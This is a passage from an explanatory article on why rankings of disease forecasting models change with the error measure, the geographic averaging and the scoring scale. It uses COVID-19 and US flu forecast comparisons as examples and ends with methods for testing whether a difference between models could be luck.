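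Djorno and colleagues calculated their 24% average reduction for the states by averaging the mean squared errors over all the states for each model and then dividing one average by the other, rather than by averaging each state's own reduction. States with many admissions therefore dominate the result. Suppose search data cut the mean squared error in a large state from 10,000 to 7,000 and doubled it in a small one from 100 to 200. The ratio of the averages is 7,200 / 10,100 = 0.71, a 29% improvement, even though the small state's forecasts became much worse. The average of the two states' ratios is 1.35, a 35% increase in error. In the real data, the cleaned searches improved the forecasts for 88% of the states, so the gain was not confined to a few large ones.

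The larger national gain has two likely causes. First, flu seasons rise and fall in many states at about the same time, so a model that relies on past admissions misses the turning point in many states at once. If adding search data lets the model catch the turning point, it removes an error that the states share, and shared error makes up more of the national error than of any one state's. Second, search data are worse for small states. Google reports zero when too few people in a state search for a term, and in one set of searches the share of zeros rose from 64% to 84% within two weeks in February 2024.

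The evidence for the national gain is weaker because it comes from a single series of 80 weeks. A test of the difference in average error gave a p-value of 0.37 for the nation, but a second test, designed for comparing forecasts, gave 0.044. For the states, the first test gave a p-value of about 0.000003, but it treated 80 weeks in 51 places as 4,080 independent observations. When forecasts for different states miss the same turn in the same week, their errors are not independent, so that p-value overstates the certainty of the state result.

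## A worked case: forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths and cases

Two studies from one research group show most of the reversals described so far. Ma and Yang scored forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths, and a few months later Ma and colleagues scored forecasts of deaths and cases. Both studies cover July 4, 2020 to October 9, 2021 and report RMSE, MAE and correlation on raw counts, once for the nation and once as an average over the 51 states. The scores below are averages over the four horizons unless a specific horizon is given.

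### The teams

Ma and Yang kept the six best teams among those with no gaps in their forecasts. These were COVIDhub-ensemble, UMass-MechBayes, MOBS-GLEAM_COVID (Northeastern University), LANL-GrowthRate (Los Alamos National Laboratory), UA-EpiCovDA (University of Arizona) and epiforecasts-ensemble1 (a group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine). For cases, Ma and colleagues kept COVIDhub-ensemble, LANL-GrowthRate, USC-SI_kJalpha, JHU_CSSE-DECOM (Johns Hopkins University), CU-select (Columbia University) and Karlen-pypm (the physicist Dean Karlen).

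Neither paper states which measure was used to pick the best teams, so a team that did well on only one of the three measures may have been left out. The selection also used results from the weeks being scored, so the chosen teams probably look better against persistence than they would in new weeks.

Each table also includes persistence and the researchers' own method. For the nation, that method is a version of ARGO, the flu model described earlier. It predicts deaths from past deaths, past cases and 23 Google searches. For the states, Ma and Yang built three variants:

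- ARGO, fitted to each state separately.
- ARGOX-2Step, which combines state, regional and national estimates and uses the correlations between states.
- ARGOX-NatConstraint, which works similarly but forces the state forecasts to add up to the national one.

Every week, the final method, ARGOX-Ensemble, picks for each state the variant with the lowest mean squared error over the previous 15 weeks. The national table also has a row named ARGOX-Ensemble, but that row gives the scores of the single national ARGO model.

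### Deaths in the nation and in the states

The table ranks the eight methods in Ma and Yang's study by RMSE, in deaths per week.

| Method | RMSE, nation | Rank | RMSE, average over 51 states | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 1,858 | 1 | 82.9 | 2 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1,886 | 2 | 76.7 | 1 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 2,033 | 3 | 89.8 | 3 |
| ARGOX-Ensemble | 2,747 | 4 | 97.2 | 4 |
| LANL-GrowthRate | 2,755 | 5 | 105.4 | 6 |
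| UA-EpiCovDA | 2,885 | 6 | 104.4 | 5 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3,039 | 7 | 158.7 | 8 |
| Persistence | 3,355 | 8 | 115.0 | 7 |

The two rankings are similar. Three pairs of neighbouring methods swap places, and no method moves more than one position. But one swap changes which method ranks first, and another changes whether a method beats persistence.

The scores for each horizon show where the change in first place comes from.

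| Weeks ahead | UMass-MechBayes, nation | Hub ensemble, nation | UMass-MechBayes, states | Hub ensemble, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,320 | 1,389 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| 2 | 1,741 | 1,706 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| 3 | 2,128 | 2,015 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
| 4 | 2,242 | 2,432 | 107.1 | 92.8 |

For national forecasts, UMass-MechBayes and the ensemble each have the lower RMSE at two of the four horizons. The ensemble's RMSE is 1.5% lower averaged over the first three weeks, so UMass-MechBayes ranks first overall only because of the fourth week. UMass-MechBayes has the lower national MAE at every horizon, and its MAE is 5% lower overall. For state forecasts, the ensemble has the lower RMSE and MAE at all four horizons.

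At four weeks, UMass-MechBayes has an 8% lower RMSE than the ensemble for the nation but a 15% higher one over the states. Errors cancelling between states could explain this. As with the flu forecasts earlier, dividing the national MAE by the sum of the 51 state MAEs roughly shows how much of the state error remains in the total.

| Method | MAE, nation | MAE, average over 51 states | National MAE as a share of the state MAEs added up |
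|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 1,270 | 48.4 | 51% |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1,338 | 46.2 | 57% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 2,001 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Persistence | 2,483 | 69.6 | 70% |

At four weeks alone, the share is 51% for UMass-MechBayes and 61% for the ensemble. The ensemble's state errors were smaller, but more of them seem to have been in the same direction. This could have happened if many teams missed the same turn in the epidemic, since combining their forecasts removes the errors that differ between teams and keeps the ones they share.

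There are at least two other explanations. A team's national forecast may not be the sum of its state forecasts, in which case the share is weak evidence of cancellation. Or UMass-MechBayes may have done badly in a few large states that dominate the state average. Telling these explanations apart would require each team's weekly forecasts for every state, which the published tables don't include.

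Persistence has the highest share because it lags a national wave in nearly every state at once.

### One ensemble's large misses

Compared with persistence, epiforecasts-ensemble1 has a 9% lower RMSE for the nation but a 38% higher RMSE over the states. Its state MAE is only 3% higher, and at three and four weeks ahead it is 1% lower.

Squaring the errors probably explains the difference between the two state scores. The average state RMSE is 2.2 times the average state MAE for epiforecasts-ensemble1, and 1.65 times for persistence. So epiforecasts-ensemble1's forecasts were about as accurate as persistence's in a typical week, but with some very large misses. These may have come from a few large states, or from a few weeks in many states.

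The large misses did not lead to a poor national score, either because they cancelled out in the total or because the team forecast the nation separately. A separate forecast seems more likely, because the work Ma and Yang cite for this team uses both national and subnational case counts to estimate the spread of the virus.

Ma and Yang plot each team's RMSE in each state on heatmaps, but these show every value above 200 as 200. The persistence forecast for California has an RMSE of 329 at one week and 801 at four weeks, so the heatmaps can't show differences in the states where very large errors are most likely.

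For the nation, LANL-GrowthRate has a lower RMSE than UA-EpiCovDA but a higher MAE. Over the states, UA-EpiCovDA has the lower RMSE and LANL-GrowthRate the lower MAE, but the gaps are under 1%, so it is fairer to call the two models level there than to rank them.

### Equal state errors, unequal national errors

The case forecasts in the study by Ma and colleagues show cancellation more clearly, because three methods have almost the same state MAE.

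| Method | MAE, states | MAE, nation | RMSE, states | RMSE, nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL-GrowthRate | 4,559 | 161,690 | 7,163 | 219,442 |
| JHU_CSSE-DECOM | 4,576 | 180,461 | 7,352 | 252,617 |
| Persistence | 4,587 | 191,392 | 6,748 | 256,241 |

Persistence and LANL-GrowthRate have state MAEs within 1% of each other, but the national MAE of persistence is 18% higher because its state errors cancelled less when added up.

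Persistence has the lowest RMSE of the three over the states but the highest for the nation, so an author could make LANL-GrowthRate look better or worse than persistence by choosing which table to print. Over the states, the choice of measure would also change the result, because LANL-GrowthRate is narrowly ahead of persistence on MAE.

### A higher correlation with a higher error

Some of the sharpest disagreements between measures are among Ma and Yang's own variants. These are the state averages for deaths four weeks ahead:

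| Method | RMSE | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 155.28 | 101.86 | 0.53 |
| ARGOX-NatConstraint | 200.79 | 133.17 | 0.39 |
| ARGOX-2Step | 239.85 | 148.06 | 0.63 |

ARGOX-2Step comes first on correlation and last on both error measures. Its RMSE is 54% higher than that of persistence.

Ma and Yang also publish state-level scores for their own variants, so readers can check whether the disagreement comes from the averaging. The table gives scores for six places, again for forecasts four weeks ahead. "Tied" stands for ARGOX-NatConstraint.

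| Place | RMSE: persistence | RMSE: 2Step | RMSE: tied | Correlation: persistence | Correlation: 2Step | Correlation: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 801 | 863 | 510 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Illinois | 246 | 727 | 560 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Connecticut | 60 | 119 | 88 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Maine | 19 | 23 | 81 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Washington, D.C. | 8.6 | 13.7 | 78 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
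| Alaska | 11.9 | 12.4 | 73 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

In all six places, ARGOX-2Step has both a higher correlation and a higher RMSE than persistence. The two metrics therefore rank the forecasts differently within single states, even without averaging.

In Connecticut, ARGOX-2Step has twice the RMSE of persistence but a higher correlation with deaths, 0.90 against 0.73. If both forecasts were shifted and rescaled in hindsight to minimize RMSE, their errors would be 0.44 and 0.68 standard deviations, so ARGOX-2Step's RMSE would be 36% lower. Its original forecasts moved with the deaths but were at the wrong level or swung too widely, and neither fault affects correlation.

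Averaging makes the gap in RMSE look larger. Florida, Illinois and Michigan account for 29% of the difference between the average RMSEs of ARGOX-2Step and persistence. In Florida, ARGOX-2Step also had a lower correlation than persistence, at 0.37 against 0.56.

### Tying the states to the national forecast

Ma and Yang introduced ARGOX-NatConstraint because their national forecast was more accurate than the sum of their state forecasts. The new method has a lower average RMSE than ARGOX-2Step at horizons of two weeks or more, and the difference is 16% at four weeks. But its average correlation is lower at every horizon.

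The state scores show how the average RMSE can improve while the average correlation gets worse. From ARGOX-2Step to the tied version, California's RMSE falls by 353 deaths, while the RMSEs of Alaska, Maine and Washington, D.C. rise by 183 in total, so the average over these four places improves. The average correlation counts each place equally, and it falls because California gains only 0.03 while the three small places lose between 0.47 and 0.49 each.

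Part of the damage in small places comes from the formula. Ma and Yang look for the state forecasts that add up to the national forecast and have the smallest error variance. In their solution, the term that closes the gap between the national forecast and the sum of the state forecasts simplifies to the gap divided by 49, the number of places in the joint model, which leaves out Hawaii and Vermont. Every place gets the same adjustment, whatever its size. If the state forecasts add up to 4,900 fewer deaths than the national forecast, the formula adds 100 deaths to California's forecast and 100 to Alaska's.

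The scores fit this, since the tied version's RMSEs in Alaska, Washington, D.C. and Maine are nearly the same (73, 78 and 81), although the three differ in how many deaths they had and how hard they were to forecast. An adjustment of about 75 deaths per place would correspond to a typical gap of around 3,700 deaths nationally. The MinT method described earlier would have put most of that gap into the states with the least reliable forecasts, usually the large ones.

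The same formula can't explain most of California's improvement. Adding a number to each forecast can't change the RMSE by more than the root mean square of those numbers, so an adjustment of about 75 deaths could not cut California's RMSE by 353. The rest must come from other differences between the variants. For example, ARGOX-2Step models six states separately from the others, and the tied version includes four of those six in its joint model. Ma and Yang did not test these differences one at a time.

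### Two case models on which the measures disagree

In the state case forecasts, Karlen-pypm and USC-SI_kJalpha show opposite disagreements. (The caption of the published table calls these deaths, but the numbers are cases.)

| Method | RMSE, states | MAE, states | Correlation, states |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 5,958 | 3,958 | 0.83 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 6,654 | 4,177 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 6,748 | 4,587 | 0.78 |
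| CU-select | 8,423 | 4,846 | 0.75 |
| Karlen-pypm | 11,390 | 5,904 | 0.82 |

Karlen-pypm has the worst RMSE and MAE of the eight methods in the full table but ties for second on correlation. In the national table, it again has the worst RMSE and MAE but the highest correlation, at 0.91.

The model's errors grow unusually fast with the horizon. Its national RMSE one week ahead is 131,338 cases, slightly better than persistence. Four weeks ahead, it is 676,409, against 364,599 for persistence. One would expect this pattern from a model that gets the direction of the epidemic right but extrapolates the growth too far. The four-week RMSE makes up 46% of the sum used to calculate the model's average.

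The correlations support that reading. Four weeks ahead, Karlen-pypm has a national correlation of 0.83 and persistence has 0.65. If both forecasts were optimally shifted and rescaled, Karlen-pypm would have a 27% lower RMSE than persistence, so its disadvantage comes from level and scale. If its average level was right, its forecasts must have varied roughly 2.3 times as widely as the real counts to produce its RMSE. That estimate assumes that persistence forecasts have about the same average and spread as the counts, which is reasonable because they are the same series four weeks late. A plot of the forecasts would show whether the problem was overshooting or a constant bias, which can't be determined from the tables.

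USC-SI_kJalpha ranks second on state RMSE but ties for last on state correlation. Its national correlation is 0.89, the same as the Hub ensemble's, so it had no general problem following the epidemic's course. It probably did very badly in a handful of small states. One week ahead, its average state correlation is 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the ensemble. If it matched the ensemble everywhere else, four or five states with a correlation of zero would explain the gap. Errors in small states would barely affect an average RMSE in the thousands. This is a guess, because Ma and colleagues give state-by-state numbers only for their own methods and persistence.

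### Inconsistent scores and revised data

Persistence only repeats the latest count, so it should have a single score for a given period. But its average state RMSE for deaths is 119.4 in Ma and Yang's comparison of their own variants, 115.0 in their comparison with other teams, and 116.3 in the later study by Ma and colleagues, although all three nominally cover the same period and 51 places.

The scores may differ between tables because the tables cover different weeks. For the comparison with other teams, Ma and Yang mention 29 "prediction submission records", although the period contains 67 weekly totals, and they don't explain the difference. Johns Hopkins also kept revising its counts, so a later download could give different scores. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one table than between tables.

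The second study's row for MOBS-GLEAM_COVID may contain a copying error. The model's average state RMSE is 89.8 in the first study and 91.9 in the second, for the same forecasts. Its two-week score in the second study, 77.62, is identical to the score of the researchers' own method in the next row. MOBS-GLEAM_COVID ranks third with either average.

Revisions and backlogs also affect the scores of individual states. The one-week RMSE of persistence is 1.4 times its MAE in Washington, D.C., but 2.6 times in Indiana and 3.1 times in Maryland. A few very large errors must dominate the RMSE in those two states, most likely because of reporting spikes. In Delaware, where reported deaths jumped in July 2021, none of Ma and Yang's variants has a correlation above 0.37 at any horizon.

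### Researchers who score their own method

Ma and Yang computed their forecasts after the outcomes were known, while the Hub teams had to submit theirs beforehand. Ma and Yang limited this advantage by using the unrevised New York Times counts and choosing the search terms from data before July 2020, but they could still see how well a design worked over the test period before settling on it.

This matters for ARGOX-Ensemble's ranking, although the method came fourth on most measures, so the tables do little to promote it. It matters less for the reversals between other teams, because Ma and Yang did not make those forecasts and had no obvious reason to favour one over another.

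### What happened when the period grew

Both papers later appeared in journals with longer test periods. Ma and Yang extended theirs to March 5, 2022, which added the winter Omicron wave. Their variants still ranked in opposite orders by correlation and RMSE. Four weeks ahead, ARGOX-2Step still had the highest correlation of the three methods compared above (0.56, against 0.49 for persistence and 0.34 for the tied version) and the highest RMSE (254, against 170 for persistence and 214 for the tied version).

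The team rankings were less stable. *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2023) extended the period to August 13, 2022. For state deaths, the Hub ensemble stayed first on RMSE, and its lead over UMass-MechBayes grew from 7% to 23%. Persistence rose from seventh to fourth, ahead of MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, LANL-GrowthRate and UA-EpiCovDA.

For state cases, the order changed almost completely. Six methods are in both the shorter and the longer comparison:

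| Method | RMSE to October 2021 | RMSE to August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 5,958 | 16,841 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 6,654 | 33,077 |
| ARGOX-Joint-Ensemble, the researchers' own | 6,668 | 16,610 |
| Persistence | 6,748 | 17,291 |
| CU-select | 8,423 | 14,141 |
| Karlen-pypm | 11,390 | 18,678 |

CU-select rose from fifth of the six to first, and USC-SI_kJalpha fell from second place to last. The RMSE of persistence more than doubled, which suggests that the Omicron weeks, with their far higher counts, now supply most of the squared error. The ranking to August 2022 therefore largely reflects how each method handled that one wave. The researchers had also changed their own method in the meantime, so its two scores are for different models.

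Some numbers in the longer comparison look wrong. LANL-GrowthRate has a state RMSE for deaths of 191 one week ahead and 105 two weeks ahead, and UA-EpiCovDA and epiforecasts-ensemble1 show the same pattern. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so either these teams had a few extreme one-week misses or the table contains mistakes. With one-week RMSEs near 90, LANL-GrowthRate and UA-EpiCovDA would both have ranked ahead of persistence.

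The correlations of USC-SI_kJalpha for state cases are 0.87, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.61 at the four horizons, the same as in the shorter period, although its average RMSE is five times as high. Ma and colleagues may have copied them over by mistake. If the correlations are correct, USC-SI_kJalpha would move from joint last place on correlation to second.

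## How often rankings change, and how to tell a change from noise

The COVID-19 comparisons contain many ranking reversals, but they come from one research group and cover eight methods per table. In evaluations of the forecast hubs, which cover more models and seasons, the best few models usually stay near the top when the scale of scoring changes, while lower-ranked models can move many places.

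### Counts against logarithms in Europe

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* scored the same European forecasts on both raw counts and their logarithms. It compared seven models that submitted forecasts on at least 46 dates between March 2021 and December 2022.

For a single target, such as cases in Germany two weeks ahead, the two scales mostly ranked the models the same way, though they agreed less at longer horizons. This is expected for point forecasts because taking logarithms keeps numbers in order. If two forecasts are both too high, the higher one is worse on either scale. Two forecasts can swap places only when one is too high and the other too low.

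Averaged over dates and countries, the models' relative skill changed considerably between the two scales, because the scales weight large and small counts very differently. Among the case forecasts, the ILM-EKF model and the persistence baseline changed most.

ILM-EKF did better on the log scale, which penalises overshooting less. The baseline did worse because its prediction intervals often reached down to zero. On the log(x + 1) scale, an interval from 0 to 50 cases is as wide as one from 1,000 to about 51,000. This penalty comes from interval width, so it would not appear in a ranking of medians by MAE.

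The hub's ensemble stayed first on both scales. Bosse and colleagues had already removed some wildly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of any model's total, because these influenced the averages too much. They note that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts, so rankings in practice may be less stable than theirs.

### US flu forecasts, 2021 to 2023

Mathis and colleagues also scored forecasts of flu admissions on both counts and logarithms. In each season, the same five models ranked highest on both scales. The table shows some of the 18 models from 2022–23. Scores are relative to persistence, and lower is better.

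| Model | Relative WIS, counts | Relative WIS, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

On the log scale, PSI-DICE and MIGHTE-Nsemble moved ahead of CMU-TimeSeries within the top five, by margins too small to show at two decimal places. JHU_IDD-CovidSP also rose, from last place to sixth. Its 95% intervals contained 80% of the observed values, compared with 74% for the baseline, so its forecasts were probably reasonable in most weeks and very wrong for some large counts.

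In Mathis and colleagues' table for 2021–22, the top five teams ranked the same on counts and logarithms, but not all lower teams did, although the paper says that every team's rank was the same. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH fell from eighth of 23 on counts to thirteenth on logarithms, and CU-ensemble rose from twelfth to a tie for sixth. On counts, the models in seventh to twelfth place had relative scores between 1.00 and 1.08, so a small change in a model's score could move it several places.

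Differences between states were much larger than differences between scales. In 2022–23, models' relative WIS in individual states ranged from 0.32 to 12.35. The ensemble varied least, from 0.63 to 1.00. Five models that season had more than half of their forecasts in the best and worst quarters of the field combined, so their overall rank depended on how the good and bad forecasts happened to balance.

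### The 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used logarithms for its main score and left out the national forecasts. The ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models, losing only to UMass-flusion, and it beat persistence in every jurisdiction. Models generally beat persistence by more in populous places such as Texas and California than in Alaska or Puerto Rico.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, likewise found that case forecasts generally did better against the baseline in states than in counties. This is probably because counts are more regular in large places. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, measured regularity on a scale from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a perfect wave, and found that it rose with population. Scoring on logarithms gives more weight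 to small places, where chance plays a larger part.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CDC could improve its ensemble by giving more weight to models that had recently done well. The researchers built six versions, combining the models by mean or median and weighting them by their performance over the last two, four or six weeks. The table gives the best version in each season, with its WIS relative to the existing unweighted ensemble.

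| Season | Best for the nation | Best for the states |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 4-week median and 6-week median, 0.97 | 2-week median, 0.87 |
| 2023–24 | 6-week median, 0.91 | 6-week mean, 0.94 |
| 2024–25 | 2-week mean, 0.80 | 2-week median and 2-week mean, 0.96 |

Choosing a forecast from one column of results can turn out badly. The 2-week mean was the best version for the nation in 2024–25, but in 2022–23 its national WIS was 62% higher than that of persistence. Across the states in 2022–23, it ranked second of the eight forecasts compared. The national and state versions also combined different sets of models, so they are different forecasts with the same name. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be preferable until one version wins more consistently.

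Rankings can reverse between the nation and its regions even when the forecast quantity doesn't grow with population. Redman and Mullany also forecast the percentage of Canadian laboratory tests that were positive for COVID-19. Persistence had a slightly lower national WIS than their model (0.36 against 0.40), but its regional WIS was more than twice their model's (1.03 against 0.46).

### Why a large study found few changes

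*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small discrepancies between measures, especially between measures of the same kind, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors. This is compatible with the reversals above because the study ranked methods by accuracy within each series and then averaged the ranks, which removes most of the effect of size.

In the earlier five-state example, method A had the smaller error in the large state and method B in the four small ones. Each method has only one forecast per state, so absolute, squared and percentage errors rank the two methods the same way within a state. A's average rank is therefore (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.8 and B's is 1.2 on all three measures. Averaging the errors instead of the ranks puts A first on MAE but B first on percentage error.

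A study can find that measures agree on average ranks even though averaging errors in raw counts over states gives a different winner from averaging errors in logarithms. The disagreement will be small if the regions are similar in size, if the same method is best in both large and small regions, or if there are few methods and they differ a lot in quality. With 23 models, some are almost certain to be nearly tied, and those can swap ranks for trivial reasons.

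### Testing whether a difference could be luck

The standard test for comparing two forecasting methods comes from a 1995 paper by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. The evaluator first chooses a loss, such as the absolute or squared error, and subtracts method B's loss from method A's in each week. With T weeks, d̄ for the average difference and h for the horizon in weeks, the statistic is:

DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

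V = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the weekly differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart. The covariances matter because forecasts for neighbouring weeks often miss the same turning point. If the two methods are equally accurate and the record is long, DM falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose two methods forecast two weeks ahead for eight weeks, and A's absolute error minus B's is 4, 6, 5, 3, −1, −2, 0 and 1. The average difference is 2 in B's favour. The variance of the differences, γ₀, is 7.5, and the covariance between consecutive differences, γ₁, is 5.25.

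| | V | Standard error of the average | DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the weeks as independent | 7.5 | 0.97 | 2.07 |
| Including the covariance | 18 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

Treating the weeks as independent makes B's lead look statistically significant. Including the covariance shows that luck could easily explain it, because B's advantage comes from a single run of four weeks. Eight weeks are too few for the test to be reliable, but the calculation is the same for sixty. Data from real epidemics may require more covariances than the formula includes, since a method that misjudges a wave can be wrong for months.

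The test compares the methods on one loss only, so B may be significantly better on absolute error while A is better on squared error. If the loss averages raw-count errors over states, the test mostly compares the methods in the largest states.

### How much evidence fifty states provide

Fifty states over 60 weeks give 3,000 forecasts at each horizon, but the states share epidemic waves, so these forecasts provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent comparisons would.

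If the differences in loss have a correlation of ρ between any two of N states, averaging over the states is as informative as averaging over this many independent ones:

effective number of states = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the differences in any two states have a correlation of 0.2, 50 states are worth about 4.6 independent ones. If the correlation between one week's difference and the next is also positive, at 0.5, and halves with each further week, 60 weeks are worth about 20 independent ones. The 3,000 forecasts from 50 states over 60 weeks therefore carry about as much information as 93 independent comparisons. The true standard error is 5.7 times the one calculated by treating the forecasts as independent, so a lead that appears to be five standard errors is less than one.

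A simple way to keep the number of states from inflating the sample is to average the losses over all states in each week and then test the 60 weekly averages. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) does this by month when comparing disease forecasts across municipalities, applying the Diebold–Mariano test to the sequence of monthly scores.

### Resampling whole weeks

Another approach is to ask how the ranking would look if the record had contained a different mix of weeks. The evaluator can simulate this with a bootstrap, which draws new records from the old one at random:

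1. Keep all states and all methods together within each week, so that the resampled data preserve the links between states.
2. Draw blocks of several consecutive weeks, with replacement, until there are as many weeks as in the original record.
3. Recompute every method's score and rank from the new record.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often each method comes first and how much the gap between any two methods varies.

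Drawing blocks of consecutive weeks preserves the dependence between neighbouring weeks. In the eight-week example, drawing single weeks gives a standard error of 0.97 for the average difference, while drawing two-week blocks gives 1.33, closer to the 1.5 from the formula. The block length is a judgement call. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* uses three-month blocks and repeats the calculation with six- and twelve-month blocks to check whether the conclusion holds.

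Resampling also shows when a few weeks decide a ranking. In the 2024–25 flu season, Redman and Mullany's submitted model beat both persistence and CMU-TimeSeries in the first five weeks, for the nation and for the states. It then overshot the peak in January and February, and its national MAE for the season was 35% higher than that of persistence. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) attributed much of their own Carnegie Mellon team's poor COVID-19 score to the first week, when their model relied on past seasons and greatly overestimated admissions in states that had no wave. Many resampled records would leave that week out, and the team would rank higher in those.

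The Diebold–Mariano test uses the weekly differences in loss between two methods. It doesn't work for correlation, because each week's contribution depends on the means and standard deviations of the whole record. The quiet and busy halves of a record can each have a correlation of −1 while the whole record has a correlation near 1, as happened with the large and small states earlier. Resampling does work, because the evaluator recomputes both methods' correlations on each whole resampled record and looks at how the difference varies.

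The same applies to an average of per-state RMSEs, since each RMSE is the square root of an average over all weeks. An evaluator can test squared errors week by week, but that corresponds to a pooled RMSE.

### Many methods, one winner

A test of two methods assumes that the evaluator chose them before seeing the scores. If the evaluator instead picks the winner from a long list and tests it against the others, a method that was only lucky can appear better. If 20 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5%, the best will on average appear about 9% better than the typical one. Among 23 models there are 253 possible pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about 13 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level.

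The evaluator can guard against mistaking noise for a real difference by fixing the comparisons in advance, using a stricter threshold when comparing many pairs of methods, or reporting how often each method comes first across the resampled records. UMass-MechBayes led the COVID-19 ensemble by 1.5% for the nation, but the ensemble would probably lead in many of the resampled records.

### Missing forecasts

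Missing forecasts can distort a ranking however long the record is. In 2022–23, UNC_IDD-InfluPaint had a lower mean WIS than persistence (61.1 against 67.7), but it was 5% worse in the pairwise comparison described earlier, which corrects for missing forecasts.

The same model, InfluPaint, had a larger gap between its rankings two years later. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, it ranked first of 36 models in 2024–25 by mean WIS and by MAE, but eleventh by relative WIS. Its mean WIS was 97.9 and its relative WIS 0.71. If both were computed on raw counts, persistence had a mean WIS of about 138 (97.9/0.71) on the forecasts the two models had in common. Redman and Mullany report 163 for persistence over the states and the whole season, so InfluPaint had probably skipped some of the harder forecasts. The InfluPaint paper doesn't explain the gap,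 which could also arise if relative WIS was computed on logarithms.

A significance test needs the same care. *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (Wadsworth and Niemi, 2024) compared its model with each 2023–24 competitor only on the forecasts both had made. The model beat all but one of 20 models over the season, but did poorly in Montana and in a few weeks.

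Teams can also submit different things for the same horizon. In 2023–24, the true count for the first horizon was already available when teams submitted. Some teams reported that count and others forecast it anyway, according to *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*. CDC left that horizon out of its ranking.

### One season is one sample

Resampling the weeks of one season can't show how a method would do in a different season. Three of CDC's top five in 2022–23 (the ensemble, MIGHTE-Nsemble and MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH) were in its top five again in 2023–24. But MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH ranked behind persistence in 2021–22, the season before it came first.

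Teams also change their methods without renaming them. Shemetov and Weber's team began the 2024–25 flu season with a plain average of three simple models and had changed the mix three times by mid-January. InfluPaint ranked 24th of 27 models by mean WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later, after its developers refined its training data and algorithm.
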